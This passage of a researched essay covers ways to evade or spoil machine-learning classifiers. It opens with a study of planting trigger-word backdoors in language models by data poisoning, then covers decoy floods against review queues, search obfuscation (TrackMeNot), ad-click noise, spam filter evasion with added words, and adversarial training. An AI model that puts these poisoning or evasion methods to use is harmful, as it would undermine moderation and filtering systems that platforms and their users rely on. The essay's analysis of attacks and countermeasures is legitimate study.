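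A trigger resembles the invented word because almost no clean text shows what should follow it, so the model can learn the poisoned behaviour without losing anything else it has learned. General degradation means changing the model's behaviour on ordinary material, where millions of correct examples counteract the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues did not try to cause that. They checked that their models still behaved normally without the trigger, and in the language-switching and fine-tuning experiments even a similar-looking string seldom set off the poisoned behaviour. The comparison with a word-counting filter is only an analogy, and the researchers point to another possible factor, that larger models learn more from each example.

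Even a backdoor may not last. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the German response gradually became less frequent, and how quickly this happened depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

A backdoor might still appeal to a protector, because if a moderation classifier learned to treat a certain small mark as a sign of harmless content, anyone could add the mark to a post. To plant the mark, a protector would repeatedly have to get posts that the classifier normally flags into the training data labelled as harmless. But the protector supplies only the post, and the label comes from a reviewer, a user report or another classifier. Language models are different because they learn to predict the next token, so whoever writes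 a poisoned document supplies both the trigger and the response.

### From posting to retraining

Junk data can change a classifier only if the operator collects it, keeps it after removing duplicates and suspicious items, gives it the label the protector intended, and uses it to train the next version.

Suppose, using invented proportions, that 5,000 people each post ten altered items and the operator collects half of the 50,000. Sanitisation removes 60% of those, leaving 10,000, and half of these are still in the training set at the next retraining. If 30% of the remaining 5,000 have the label the protectors intended, 1,500 items help the protectors. The other 3,500 are correctly labelled and train the classifier to recognise the alteration. Labelling therefore matters most, because a correctly labelled item helps the operator, while an item that fails at any other stage is only wasted.

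Protectors can rarely find out which posts a platform trained on or how it labelled them, because platforms don't announce this. People who alter photographs to spoil the training of face-recognition models face the same uncertainty. A spammer, by contrast, can at least check whether the next message arrives, and a flood meant only to overwhelm human reviewers doesn't have to enter the training data.

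Junk data is most likely to spoil a classifier that is trained automatically on its own verdicts, as Graham-Cumming's filter was, or on user behaviour that nobody checks. TrackMeNot's invented searches could plausibly do this, because an advertiser that doesn't recognise them as fake will label them as intended. A moderation system that trains on reviewers' decisions is much harder to poison, especially with noise that people can't see, because the reviewers will label the post by what it shows.

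## Can decoys and sheer volume defeat a classifier that is already trained?

A flood of junk posts can do damage even if the classifier is never trained on them. When a classifier flags posts for human review, the reviewers can check only so many a day, and junk that triggers the classifier uses up their time.

### One million posts and 12,000 reviews

Suppose a platform receives one million posts a day, and 1,000 of them belong to the category the operator is looking for. The classifier's recall is 90%, so it flags 900 of these. Its false-positive rate, the share of all other posts that it wrongly flags, is 1%, so it also flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 posts. Of the 10,890 posts flagged in total, only 8.3% belong to the category.

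Precision is this poor because the category is rare. If *b* is the base rate (the share of posts that belong to the category), *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When only 0.1% of posts break the rules, about eleven out of twelve flags from even a fairly accurate classifier are wrong. This is manageable if the operator's reviewers can check 12,000 flags a day, because they can then get through the whole queue and, if they make no mistakes, find all 900 rule-breaking posts in it.

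Now protectors add 100,000 decoys, harmless posts that trigger the classifier 90% of the time. The queue grows by 90,000 to 100,890, and precision falls to 0.9%. Reviewers who pick 12,000 flags at random will find about 12,000 × 900 / 100,890 = 107 of the posts they want. The classifier still flags the other 793, but they are among the 88,890 flags left unchecked the next morning.

Real reviewers seldom pick posts at random. If they start with the highest scores, decoys that score higher than the genuine posts would fill all 12,000 places, and the reviewers would find nothing. Decoys that barely exceed the threshold would end up at the bottom of the queue and do no harm.

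Flooding a classifier with decoys also works only if some step in moderation, such as human review, has limited capacity. If the operator deletes flagged posts automatically, it deletes the decoys too, with almost no extra effort, and the protector's own post is no safer because its score hasn't changed. Meta's plan to let newer models make more of the decisions would increase capacity, since adding computers is easier than hiring reviewers.

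### How much the operator can recover

The simplest countermeasure is to remove duplicates. If the 100,000 decoys are copies of 500 texts, software can group them so that a reviewer judges each text only once. That leaves about 450 extra flags, which the reviewers have time to check, so the flood fails. Protectors can vary the wording, but software can also group near-copies. The table shows what happens as the operator removes more of the decoys, with reviewers again picking at random.

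| Decoys remaining | Flags | Precision | Sought posts that reviewers find |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 10,890 | 8.3% | 900 |
| 100,000 | 100,890 | 0.9% | 107 |
| 20,000 | 28,890 | 3.1% | 374 |
| 5,000 | 15,390 | 5.8% | 702 |
| 1,000 | 11,790 | 7.6% | 900 |

The operator has to remove nearly 99% of the decoys to undo the flood completely, but removing 95% lets reviewers find more than three-quarters of what they found before it.

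Account history helps even if every decoy is different. Suppose 98% of the decoys come from accounts less than a week old, compared with 10% of all other posts. Reviewers who check older accounts first then have a queue of 810 sought posts, 8,991 ordinary false positives and 1,800 decoys. They can check all 11,601 and find 810 of the 900 sought posts, but posts from new accounts go almost unchecked. If half of the sought posts came from new accounts, which is plausible for scams, the reviewers would find only about 450.

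Rate limits make the flood harder to send. At 20 posts a day per account, sending 100,000 decoys in a day requires 5,000 accounts. If one person has bought them, they will probably be new and behave alike. Five thousand people with established accounts, each writing their own posts, would get past all three measures, but they would have to keep posting every day. In *Surveillance Countermeasures*, Daniel Howe similarly notes that web services can filter out unwanted requests from individuals far more easily than from tens of thousands of different users.

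Howe also describes ScareMail, a 2013 browser extension by Ben Grosser that adds a computer-generated story to every email sent from Gmail. The story is full of terms that the US National Security Agency supposedly searches for. In Grosser's words, "A search that returns everything is a search that returns nothing of use." In the example above, if every post triggered the classifier, precision would fall to the base rate of 0.1%. But ScareMail always puts its story in the signature, and Howe concedes that a determined agency could easily detect and filter it out. He notes that people could then write whatever they liked in the signature unmonitored.

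### Tip lines and a handcart full of phones

The best-known floods of recent years targeted human readers, and there is little sign that a trained classifier was involved. In September 2021, the anti-abortion group Texas Right to Life ran a website for anonymous tips about violations of the state's new abortion law. Opponents filled its form with invented tips and memes, some sent by automated scripts. The site soon went offline because its hosting company, GoDaddy, dropped it for breaking rules on collecting other people's personal information, so the shutdown doesn't show that the flood worked.

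In early 2025, the US government asked for reports of diversity programmes, first through a mailbox for federal employees and then through an Education Department web form for schools. Opponents shared the addresses and sent junk to both. A government mailbox normally has a spam filter, which is a classifier, but the senders wanted to waste the time of whoever read the reports. No public evidence shows how many genuine reports the staff missed or how they sorted the messages. The floods show that thousands of people will join such a protest, but they don't provide a measurement to compare with the arithmetic.

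In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video in which he faked a traffic jam on Google Maps by pulling a handcart of 99 second-hand phones through the city. All the phones were running Google Maps, which treated them as slow-moving cars and changed nearly empty streets from green to red. The system categorises each stretch of road by how phones move along it, much as a content classifier categorises content, though Google hasn't published enough detail to show how much of that step is a trained model. Weckert changed only the data the system was judging, and the effect lasted only as long as the phones were there.

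Removing duplicates would help here too. Suppose, as a simplification, that the system averages the speeds of all phones on a street, and that five cars drive at 40 km/h while the 99 phones move at 4 km/h. The average is 5.7 km/h, which looks like a jam. If the system recognised that the 99 phones were moving together and counted them as one vehicle, the average would be 34 km/h. In response to the video, Google said it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet recognise a handcart.

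### TrackMeNot's invented searches

Software processes the whole of a person's record, so decoys in it can't work by exhausting reviewers. They help only if the software can't distinguish them from the real entries or if they change its conclusions.

TrackMeNot is designed to make its searches look like the user's own. According to Peddinti and Saxena's *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, it starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches, and sends one at random after a delay. It then replaces phrases on the list with words from results pages, including those for the user's real searches, so the list gradually moves towards the user's interests. It also copies the browser's technical details, clicks on some results (avoiding adverts) and can send related searches in quick bursts.

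Peddinti and Saxena tested whether a search engine could still separate a person's real searches from TrackMeNot's decoys. To avoid asking volunteers for their searches, they used those of 60 people from three months of logs that AOL had published in 2006. They trained their classifiers on each person's first two months of searches and 42,334 searches from a separate copy of TrackMeNot. For the test, they replayed the person's last month of searches while TrackMeNot was running.

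On average, they identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook only 0.02% of the decoys for real ones. If someone made 100 searches while TrackMeNot sent 10,000, the classifier would pick out about 49 real searches and two decoys, so 96% of the searches it selected would be real. The false-positive rate is 50 times lower than in the moderation example, which is why a hundred decoys for every real search added so few false positives. An advertiser could still work out from half of someone's searches that they are training for a marathon.

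The classifiers found every real search for some people and fewer than 10% for others. They found none when Peddinti and Saxena trained them on someone else's search history instead of the person's own. TrackMeNot may therefore protect someone who has used it from their first search better than someone who installs it after years with the same account.

Sending more decoys made no difference to the better classifier. For one user, Peddinti and Saxena tried five decoy rates, up to ten searches a minute, and a logistic regression classifier identified 56.25% of the real searches at every rate. A simpler Bayesian classifier dropped from 56.25% to 0% at five a minute and to 6.25% at ten. All these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the user had probably made very few searches, and the comparison is weak evidence either way.

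The age of the logs may have made the decoys easier to detect. The real searches dated from 2006, while TrackMeNot was drawing on news feeds from the time of the experiment, so a name in the news could identify a query as a decoy. Peddinti and Saxena argue that most searches don't depend on the date, but they also suggest that collecting the training decoys in the same period as the test decoys may have helped. A search engine could do the same by running TrackMeNot itself.

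Other researchers found weaknesses without using the person's history. *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (2012) grouped searches by meaning and picked out a "nontrivial subset" of the real ones. The developers' own paper, *TrackMeNot* (2011), presents a redesign and describes the first versions as fairly simplistic and without strong privacy guarantees.

*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) mixed 390 TrackMeNot searches with 1,002 real ones from the AOL logs, and four classifiers labelled between 71.76% and 84.26% of them correctly. But 72% of the searches were real, so labelling every search real would have been 72% accurate, and two of the classifiers did no better than that. Only the Bayesian classifier, at 84.26%, and a method that compares each search with its nearest neighbours, at 80.45%, had clearly learned to tell the difference.

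### Can better decoys solve the problem?

Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, looked for limits that apply to any program of this kind. In their model, the program sends a block of *N* searches, one of which is real. The observer knows how the program works and what the user tends to search for, and has unlimited computing power. If all the searches are equally plausible for this user, the observer can only guess, with a 1 in *N* chance of being right.

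Even then, decoy searches may not protect the user. Suppose the real search is "hiking in Sardinia". If the decoys are all variations of it, the observer can't tell which wording is genuine but knows the topic. Decoys on unrelated topics hide the topic too, but if the observer learns from another source, such as a flight booking, that the user is going to Sardinia, only the real search fits. Houssiau and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between these two kinds of protection, so a program can't maximise both.

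Houssiau and colleagues also point out that if a search engine has kept its logs, it can use a method discovered today to recover real searches that TrackMeNot seemed to hide years ago. TrackMeNot's developers have partly defended it as a protest and an imperfect stopgap. Houssiau and colleagues reject this defence because the program's website promises to make profiling significantly more difficult, and users may rely on that promise.

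Schneier (2019), in *Obfuscation as a Privacy Tool*, doubts the approach for a more basic reason: he sees it as a signal-to-noise problem, in which random noise does little to hide the signal. Suppose TrackMeNot sends 1,000 searches spread evenly over 500 topics, and the user makes 20 searches about running. Most topics get about two searches, give or take one or two, while running gets 22. The advertiser can see which interest is real without identifying any decoys. For false interests to stand out as much, the noise would have to concentrate on a few of them. Even then, a commenter on Schneier's post argues, advertising software may add them to the real one.

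Schneier concedes that noise might be enough against "broad systems of financially motivated corporate surveillance". A company that profiles millions of people gains little from cleaning one record, whereas an investigator interested in one person has good reason to do so. Howe adds that preparing data already takes up 80% of the time in data-mining projects, so a little more noise could be expensive. That figure is only a rough indication, because it comes from a data analyst who had informally asked colleagues.

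Peddinti and Saxena's results weaken this reply. They used free, ready-made software and a week's worth of decoys, so a search engine would need very few resources to filter TrackMeNot. The program may go unfiltered mainly because so few people use it, about 40,000 regularly by Nissenbaum's count in 2014. If it became popular enough to distort the data, filtering it would be worth the effort.

### AdNauseam's clicks

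AdNauseam, a browser extension that Howe, Nissenbaum and Mushon Zer-Aviv built on top of an ad blocker, applies the idea to advertising. It hides adverts from the user and clicks on them in the background, with a probability the user can set. The clicks are supposed to fill advertisers' profiles with false interests and make advertisers pay for visits nobody made.

In *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, AdNauseam's developers, Howe and Nissenbaum, visited between 15 and 85 popular websites with different extensions and measured how many outside companies the browser contacted, how fast pages loaded and how much memory the browser used. AdNauseam did better than Adblock Plus and worse than uBlock Origin, the blocker it builds on. These results are useful for an ad blocker, but the developers left it to future work to test whether AdNauseam's clicks register and affect a profile.

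They did identify one reason a click might not register. To protect users from malicious adverts, AdNauseam requests the advertised page without running any of its code, so its click doesn't count if the advertising network first sends a short program that has to run.

Ethan Zuckerman, who moderated a discussion with Nissenbaum at MIT, objected that networks that already filter out bots would probably filter out AdNauseam too, because people click on a tiny fraction of one percent of banner adverts while fraudulent bots click on many. Nissenbaum replied that this would be a good outcome, because the network would then stop profiling the user. But that would protect only that user. The clicks can spoil the data for everyone only if they pass as human, which Howe and Nissenbaum expect to be more likely if the user sets a low click rate.

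Google banned AdNauseam from its Chrome store in January 2017, after the developers had distributed over 50,000 copies, mostly through that store. Google said the extension lacked a single clear purpose, which the developers dispute. Later tests suggest that Google's filters were less effective than Zuckerman expected. According to Input's *Use these privacy tools against Google's invasive ad profiling*, which cites MIT Technology Review, Google failed to filter out most of the clicks. In one test, an automated browser clicked on more than 900 Google adverts in a week, and Google eventually paid the testers $100 as the adverts' publishers. AdNauseam can therefore cost advertisers money, but a billed click doesn't show that Google inferred anything about the user's interests from it.

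### Choosing the false entries by calculation

Random decoys hide little, but a protector can instead calculate which false entries would mislead the classifier most. Jia and Gong (2018) did this in *AttriGuard* for people who rate apps on Google Play. Their data covered 16,238 users, who had each rated 23.2 of 10,000 apps on average. A neural network used these ratings to guess which of 25 cities a user lived or had lived in. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city.

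For each city, AttriGuard first uses a surrogate model to find the smallest set of changed or added ratings that would make the model predict that city. It then picks one of the cities at random and applies the corresponding changes. Because the choice is random, the operator should be able to do little better than guess where the user lives. AttriGuard doesn't require the user's real city as an input.

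The probabilities depend on how many changes the user will accept. Let *p*ᵢ be the target probability for city *i*, such as the share of all users who live there, and *n*ᵢ the number of ratings that have to change. AttriGuard picks city *i* with probability

*M*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (μ*n*ᵢ + λ)

where μ and λ are constants that make the probabilities add up to 1 and keep the average number of changes within the limit. Cities that need many changes become less likely. Suppose there are only three cities, with targets of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the user's ratings would have to change in 0, 4 and 8 places. Without a limit, the average would be 2.8 changes. With a limit of 2, μ is 0.1 and λ is 0.8, and the probabilities shift to 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%.

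Changing three or four ratings on average was enough to bring several of the classifiers below the 10% baseline. The noise also transferred to a neural network trained on entirely different users from the surrogate, which was a simpler type of model. With a limit of four changes, the network was right less than 15% of the time. TrackMeNot is less effective, even though it sends thousands of searches. But four ratings are about a sixth of what the average user had submitted, so someone who relies on the app store's recommendations might notice the difference.

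Jia and Gong also tried countermeasures. Many users' ratings follow a limited number of common patterns, so the most successful countermeasure rebuilt each user's ratings from 500 such patterns, which removes some of the entries that don't fit. With this method, the classifier's accuracy declined most slowly as the noise increased, though it still approached the baseline. The method also discarded useful information, and without any protective noise the classifier was right only 27% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary network. Jia and Gong didn't examine whether an operator could detect the false ratings more reliably in some other way. An app store that already has the user's original ratings wouldn't need to detect them, because it could ignore the changes.

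## How do adversarial inputs differ from ordinary spam?

Spam and adversarial inputs are defined by different criteria, and a countermeasure that stops one may do nothing against the other. Even so, invented searches, planted ratings and altered portraits can all look like spam to an operator, especially when people send them in large numbers.

Spam is unsolicited material sent in bulk to people, usually to sell them something or deceive them. It would still be spam if nobody had ever built a spam filter. An adversarial input is an item that someone has designed to make a model err, so it exists only in relation to a model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They stress that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and that it needs no special property, such as being a faintly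 altered photograph.

An item can be spam, an adversarial input, both or neither. An advert for cheap watches sent undisguised to a million addresses is only spam. A portrait that someone alters to mislead a classifier and posts once for friends is only an adversarial input. The watch advert becomes both when its sender adds fifty harmless words to lower a filter's score. A gardening club's newsletter to its own members is neither, even if a filter blocks it by mistake, because nobody designed it to cause that mistake.

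Bulk messages are spam only if they are meant for people. TrackMeNot sends thousands of invented searches, but only software receives them, so they are adversarial inputs. The junk that protesters sent to the US Education Department's web form was spam, because they meant it for the staff who read the reports.

The table compares undisguised spam with a single item that a protector has altered.

| | Ordinary spam | Adversarial input |
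|---|---|---|
| Intended audience | People, who must read it for it to work | A model; human viewers only have to recognise the content |
| Dependence on a particular model | None | Strong for computed perturbations, weak for random noise |
| Volume | Thousands to millions of items | Often one |
| Cost per item | Close to nothing | Anything from a short calculation to thousands of test submissions |
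| After the operator retrains the model | The filter catches more, unless the content changes | The noise may stop working, even on items already online |
| Content as a signal | Strong | Weak, because the noise disguises it |
| Sender as a signal | Strong: new accounts, past complaints | Weak: often an ordinary account with a long history |
| Repetition as a signal | Strong | None for one item, but stronger if many people use the same tool |

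### Random strings, pictures of text and harmless words

Adversarial inputs and ordinary spam came to overlap in email. A filter can block copies of known spam by comparing hashes, short codes that are the same for identical texts. Spammers can defeat this by adding a different random string to every copy, which gives each copy a different hash. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, list this trick as "hash breaking", separately from attempts to skew a message's word statistics.

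Strictly speaking, a spam message with a random string added to get past a list of hashes is not an adversarial input, because the list is not a trained model. The string makes each copy of the message different but leaves the advert unchanged. A filter that scores words has not encountered the string before and treats it as roughly neutral, so it still classifies the message by the words in the advert.

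In image spam, the sender hides the advert's text in a picture, so a filter that analyses only text has nothing to score. If the operator adds a model that analyses pictures, the sender can design the picture to mislead that model too. Gilmer and colleagues use image spam to show that an adversarial input does not have to be a small change to an existing item, since the spammer can create the picture from scratch.

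Adding harmless words to spam works only against a filter that weighs words, so this trick depends most directly on the model. According to Wittel and Wu, none of the spammers' tricks had been very effective against statistical filters by 2004. A year later, researchers showed that adding the right words could be very effective.

### How many harmless words does it take?

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) built two filters from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The first, a naive Bayes filter, combines the odds for each word, as in the earlier "allotment" example. The second, a maximum entropy filter, is a form of logistic regression that learns all its word weights together. Both are linear classifiers that give harmless words negative weights.

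The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the spammer chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Backfires | Backfires |
| Common words, best source | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Common in ordinary text but rare in spam, best source | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
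| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to the naive Bayes filter, because so many spammers were already using them that the average dictionary word had become slight evidence of spam. Adding 132 random words would have doubled the typical blocked message's distance from the filter's threshold.

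Lists that the researchers made without testing also transferred poorly. Of these lists, the one based on Reuters news articles was the best against naive Bayes, at 112 words, but the worst against the maximum entropy filter, at 735.

To find better words, a spammer needs an account that the filter protects. Lowd and Meek's method starts with a legitimate message and a spam message, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter only just classifies it as spam. The spammer then adds dictionary words to this message, each on its own, and any word that gets the message through is a good one. Further tests find the words with the largest effect.

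The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes under normal conditions, but it was more vulnerable to this method because it gave some words very large weights. An operator who chooses a filter by its ordinary accuracy may therefore choose the one that is easier to mislead.

Spammers can justify extensive testing against a filter because they send so many messages. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting ten million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. Someone trying to protect a single photograph is in a much worse position, because all the testing serves just that one image.

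Retraining was the only countermeasure that Lowd and Meek found effective. When they added up to 100 good words to each spam message, drawn from lists of 1,000, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining on messages containing such words, both filters blocked about as much spam as before. But the simulated spammer kept using the same lists, and the researchers could only "assume (and hope!)" that operators retrain faster than spammers find new words. Retraining can also backfire if the new data is poisoned, as it was in tests by Nelson and colleagues.

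### A game in which both sides pay

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which each side responds to the other. The spammer gains something when a spam message gets through and loses something with every change to it. The operator gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and blocking good mail is a much larger loss than missing spam. Collecting each piece of information about an item may also count as a loss for the operator, although for email this loss is almost zero.

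The spammer looks for the lowest-cost changes that get a message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth. Suppose the filter gives a message a score of 3 and blocks anything above 0, and each harmless word the spammer adds lowers the score by 0.5 at a cost of 1. Six words are enough to get the message through. If delivery is worth 20, the spammer adds them and gains 14. A more blatant message with a score of 12 would need 24 words, which would cost more than delivery is worth, so the spammer sends it unaltered and the filter blocks it.

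The operator can work through the same calculation in reverse. For each incoming message *x′*, the improved filter considers which spam messages a spammer would have turned into it:

P′(*x′*) = Σ P(*x*)

P(*x*) is the probability that a spam message originally reads *x*. The sum covers every *x* that the spammer would change into *x′*, plus *x′* itself if the spammer would leave it alone. A message that only just passes and contains six harmless words now looks suspicious, because a disguised advert would look the same.

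Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary naive Bayes filter with one designed to anticipate a spammer's changes, using a collection with 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the other missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the other missed 164.

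Under this formula, if a message looks like spam but six added words would have disguised it, the improved filter classifies it as legitimate, because a spammer would have added the words. Dalvi and colleagues found that this spares some good mail, but a spammer who didn't disguise a message would get through. Lowd and Meek raise a related objection to the model, which assumes that the spammer knows everything about the original filter and responds to it perfectly, but doesn't know that the operator has adjusted it.

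The researchers also let the spammer and the filter's operator take turns adapting. The improved filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but the operator's results never settled and kept alternating between two levels. The spammer adds words that the current filter rates as harmless. After retraining, the filter associates those words with spam, so the spammer drops them. The next filter is then trained on spam that lacks them and rates them as harmless again. An operator could presumably break this cycle by keeping older examples in the training data.

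### Do real adversaries optimise?

In these models, spammers look for the smallest change that gets a message past the filter. It is less clear whether anyone does this in practice, and gradient methods seem even rarer.

Gilmer and colleagues object that most research on countermeasures assumes an unrealistic task, in which the attacker is given a random item and may change it only slightly. They propose sorting cases by what the attacker is allowed to do, from making imperceptible changes to submitting anything at all. A spammer can write any text that carries the advert. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to preserve the fight but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want the stream to work and tolerate the damage.

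Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real case in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original and found no convincing one. The most common example in the literature is a stop sign with subtle alterations that mislead a self-driving car. They point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

A protector has fewer options than a spammer. Anna can't replace her portrait with a different picture that delivers the same message, and she can't crop or blur it much if she wants it to look good. Her friends are cooperative, like the boxing viewers, so the noise can be visible. But she has more reason than a spammer to find the smallest change that works.

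In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined a security company's deep-learning system for detecting phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which were passed to human experts. They report that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found techniques that had been known for decades.

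However, a queue of uncertain cases is unlikely to contain well-optimised pages. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of this kind, which blocks a page if its confidence that the page imitates a known brand is high, passes the page if its confidence is low, and sends the cases in between to staff. A successful computed perturbation would push the confidence into the low range, so the page would never reach the queue. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients, which is more cautious than their title.

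Their economic explanation doesn't depend on that sample. On Facebook, a spammer must get past several layers of checks. The first layers block large-scale activity, such as repeated testing, and few items reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The spammer may also learn the result late, which makes it hard to tell which change worked. Knowing one model's gradient is therefore of limited use against such a system.

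Apruzzese and colleagues quote a similar point from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the calculation takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces "a diverse set of attacks with no obvious watermarks". This applies to people who need thousands of items to all get through. Someone protecting a single portrait has no need for variety and can use a tool that someone else has built.

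Human skill can also replace computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much work an evasion takes.

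Phishers also have to deceive a person after misleading the model. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them what the study was about. Some pages deceived almost everyone, but most people easily recognised others as phishing. A protector doesn't have to deceive people, since it does no harm if a friend notices the noise.

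### What has changed since AI tools became common?

Some researchers still doubt that adversaries use gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper about software that detects intruders in computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using them. It bases this on earlier work by Apruzzese and others and adds no new observations.

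Adversaries can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an adversary who repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the most successful version. Lowd and Meek's word search similarly needs only the filter's verdicts. The claim that "real attackers don't compute gradients" therefore doesn't imply that they don't optimise.

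Language models have mainly made spam easier to write. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. Fluent text can mislead a filter that has learned to associate clumsy writing with spam, even if nobody designed the text to evade that filter. Lowd and Meek anticipated part of this in 2005, suggesting that spammers could use a language model to turn a list of harmless words into plausible sentences.

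If a spammer can have every message worded differently, copies become harder to recognise, and the variety that Berlin considered expensive may become cheap. The drop to 78% doesn't show how much more spam reaches people, though, because mail services also check who sent a message and how many similar ones are arriving.

Some senders avoid those checks by keeping their campaigns small. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied 1,551 malicious messages that had passed every filter at five companies over ten months. Most belonged to low-volume campaigns, which gave automated systems little data. Many senders had also registered their web addresses weeks in advance, so the addresses no longer looked new. The sample contains only messages that employees noticed and reported, so it may miss the most convincing ones.

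### Countermeasures for bulk and for single items

Sender reputation and rate limits work against bulk spam because the operator can use a sender's earlier messages to judge later ones. Suppose complaints lead a mail service to block a sender after 500 messages. A spammer with a million messages gets 0.05% of them through, however well the text misleads the filter. Someone who sends a single altered item never reaches the limit, and if their account has ten years of ordinary use, the operator has no reason to suspect them.

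Spammers try to look like many unrelated senders. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes opponents with full-time staff, compromised accounts and access to global networks of hijacked computers (botnets). A protector has a genuine account and usually wants to keep it.

Training on altered items, or robust training, works on the content of each item, so it applies to a single portrait as well as to a million emails. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* summarises an experiment in which training on altered examples raised a phishing classifier's F1 score from 86.2% to 91.7%. A text representation that tolerates misspellings, such as RETVec, also works on each item separately.

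Robust training does little against a flood of ordinary spam, which can fill the reviewers' queue even when nothing in it is disguised, so an operator that faces both adversarial inputs and spam needs countermeasures for each.

The division is less strict when a protector has to experiment. Rate limits can stop someone from submitting thousands of test versions to find noise that works, even though they can't detect a finished portrait. The protector then has to test on a surrogate model, and noise that works there may not transfer to the real classifier.

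A method of altering portraits also becomes less effective as more people use it, as coded spellings do, even if each person posts only one altered portrait. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any method that doesn't depend on the operator's current model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the operator can collect samples and train a new model on them.

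## What can the operator do against computed perturbations, and does it hold?

The operator has full access to its own classifier, so it can compute the perturbations that mislead the classifier most and train on those, without waiting for protectors to post altered pictures. This is called adversarial training, and it is the best-known countermeasure. The operator can also classify many noisy copies of a picture and take a vote, clean the picture before classifying it, or try to detect alterations.

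### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training first replaces each example with the most damaging version that the budget allows:

min over θ of the average of ( max over *x′* of *L*(θ, *x′*, *y*) ), where d(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and *y* for the correct label. The maximisation inside the brackets is the protector's problem, and the minimisation outside them is the operator's. Aleksander Madry and others set out this formula in 2017, along with projected gradient descent to do the maximising. One training step works like this:

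1. Draw a small batch of labelled pictures.
2. Perturb each picture with, say, ten steps of projected gradient descent against the network as it stands.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures, keeping their correct labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next step needs new perturbations, because the old ones may no longer mislead the adjusted network.

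A linear classifier shows the effect of adversarial training. In the earlier example, an ε of 0.02 lowered the photograph's sum from 2.59 to 0.59. Suppose another classifier uses only 100 pixels, with weights of 0.1, and gives the same photograph a sum of 1.5. The same ε lowers this sum by at most 100 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2, to 1.3. Ordinary training would favour the first classifier because it is more confident about the unaltered photograph, while adversarial training would favour the second, which uses a few strong clues instead of thousands of weak ones.

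Those weak clues help on ordinary photographs, so discarding them lowers accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers meant to resist perturbations, includes several versions of a network called ResNet-50. With ordinary training, the network classifies 76.52% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 64.02% for the best adversarially trained version.

Training also takes far more computing. Ten steps of projected gradient descent require ten gradient computations before the one that updates the parameters, so each training step takes about eleven times as much computing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the increase is even greater if the robust network also has to be much larger.

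Faster forms of adversarial training can fail completely against larger perturbations. One of them, "free" adversarial training, uses each gradient to update both the picture and the network. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained this way classified 40.23% of perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at the smallest of four noise budgets, but none at the two largest. With full ten-step training, accuracy fell from 46.95% to 11.48% as the noise budget grew.

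Training for longer doesn't necessarily help either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a network whose accuracy on perturbed test pictures jumped when the training steps were first made smaller, then fell as training continued. An operator therefore has to keep testing the network on perturbed pictures it hasn't trained on, and save the best version.

### The best results so far

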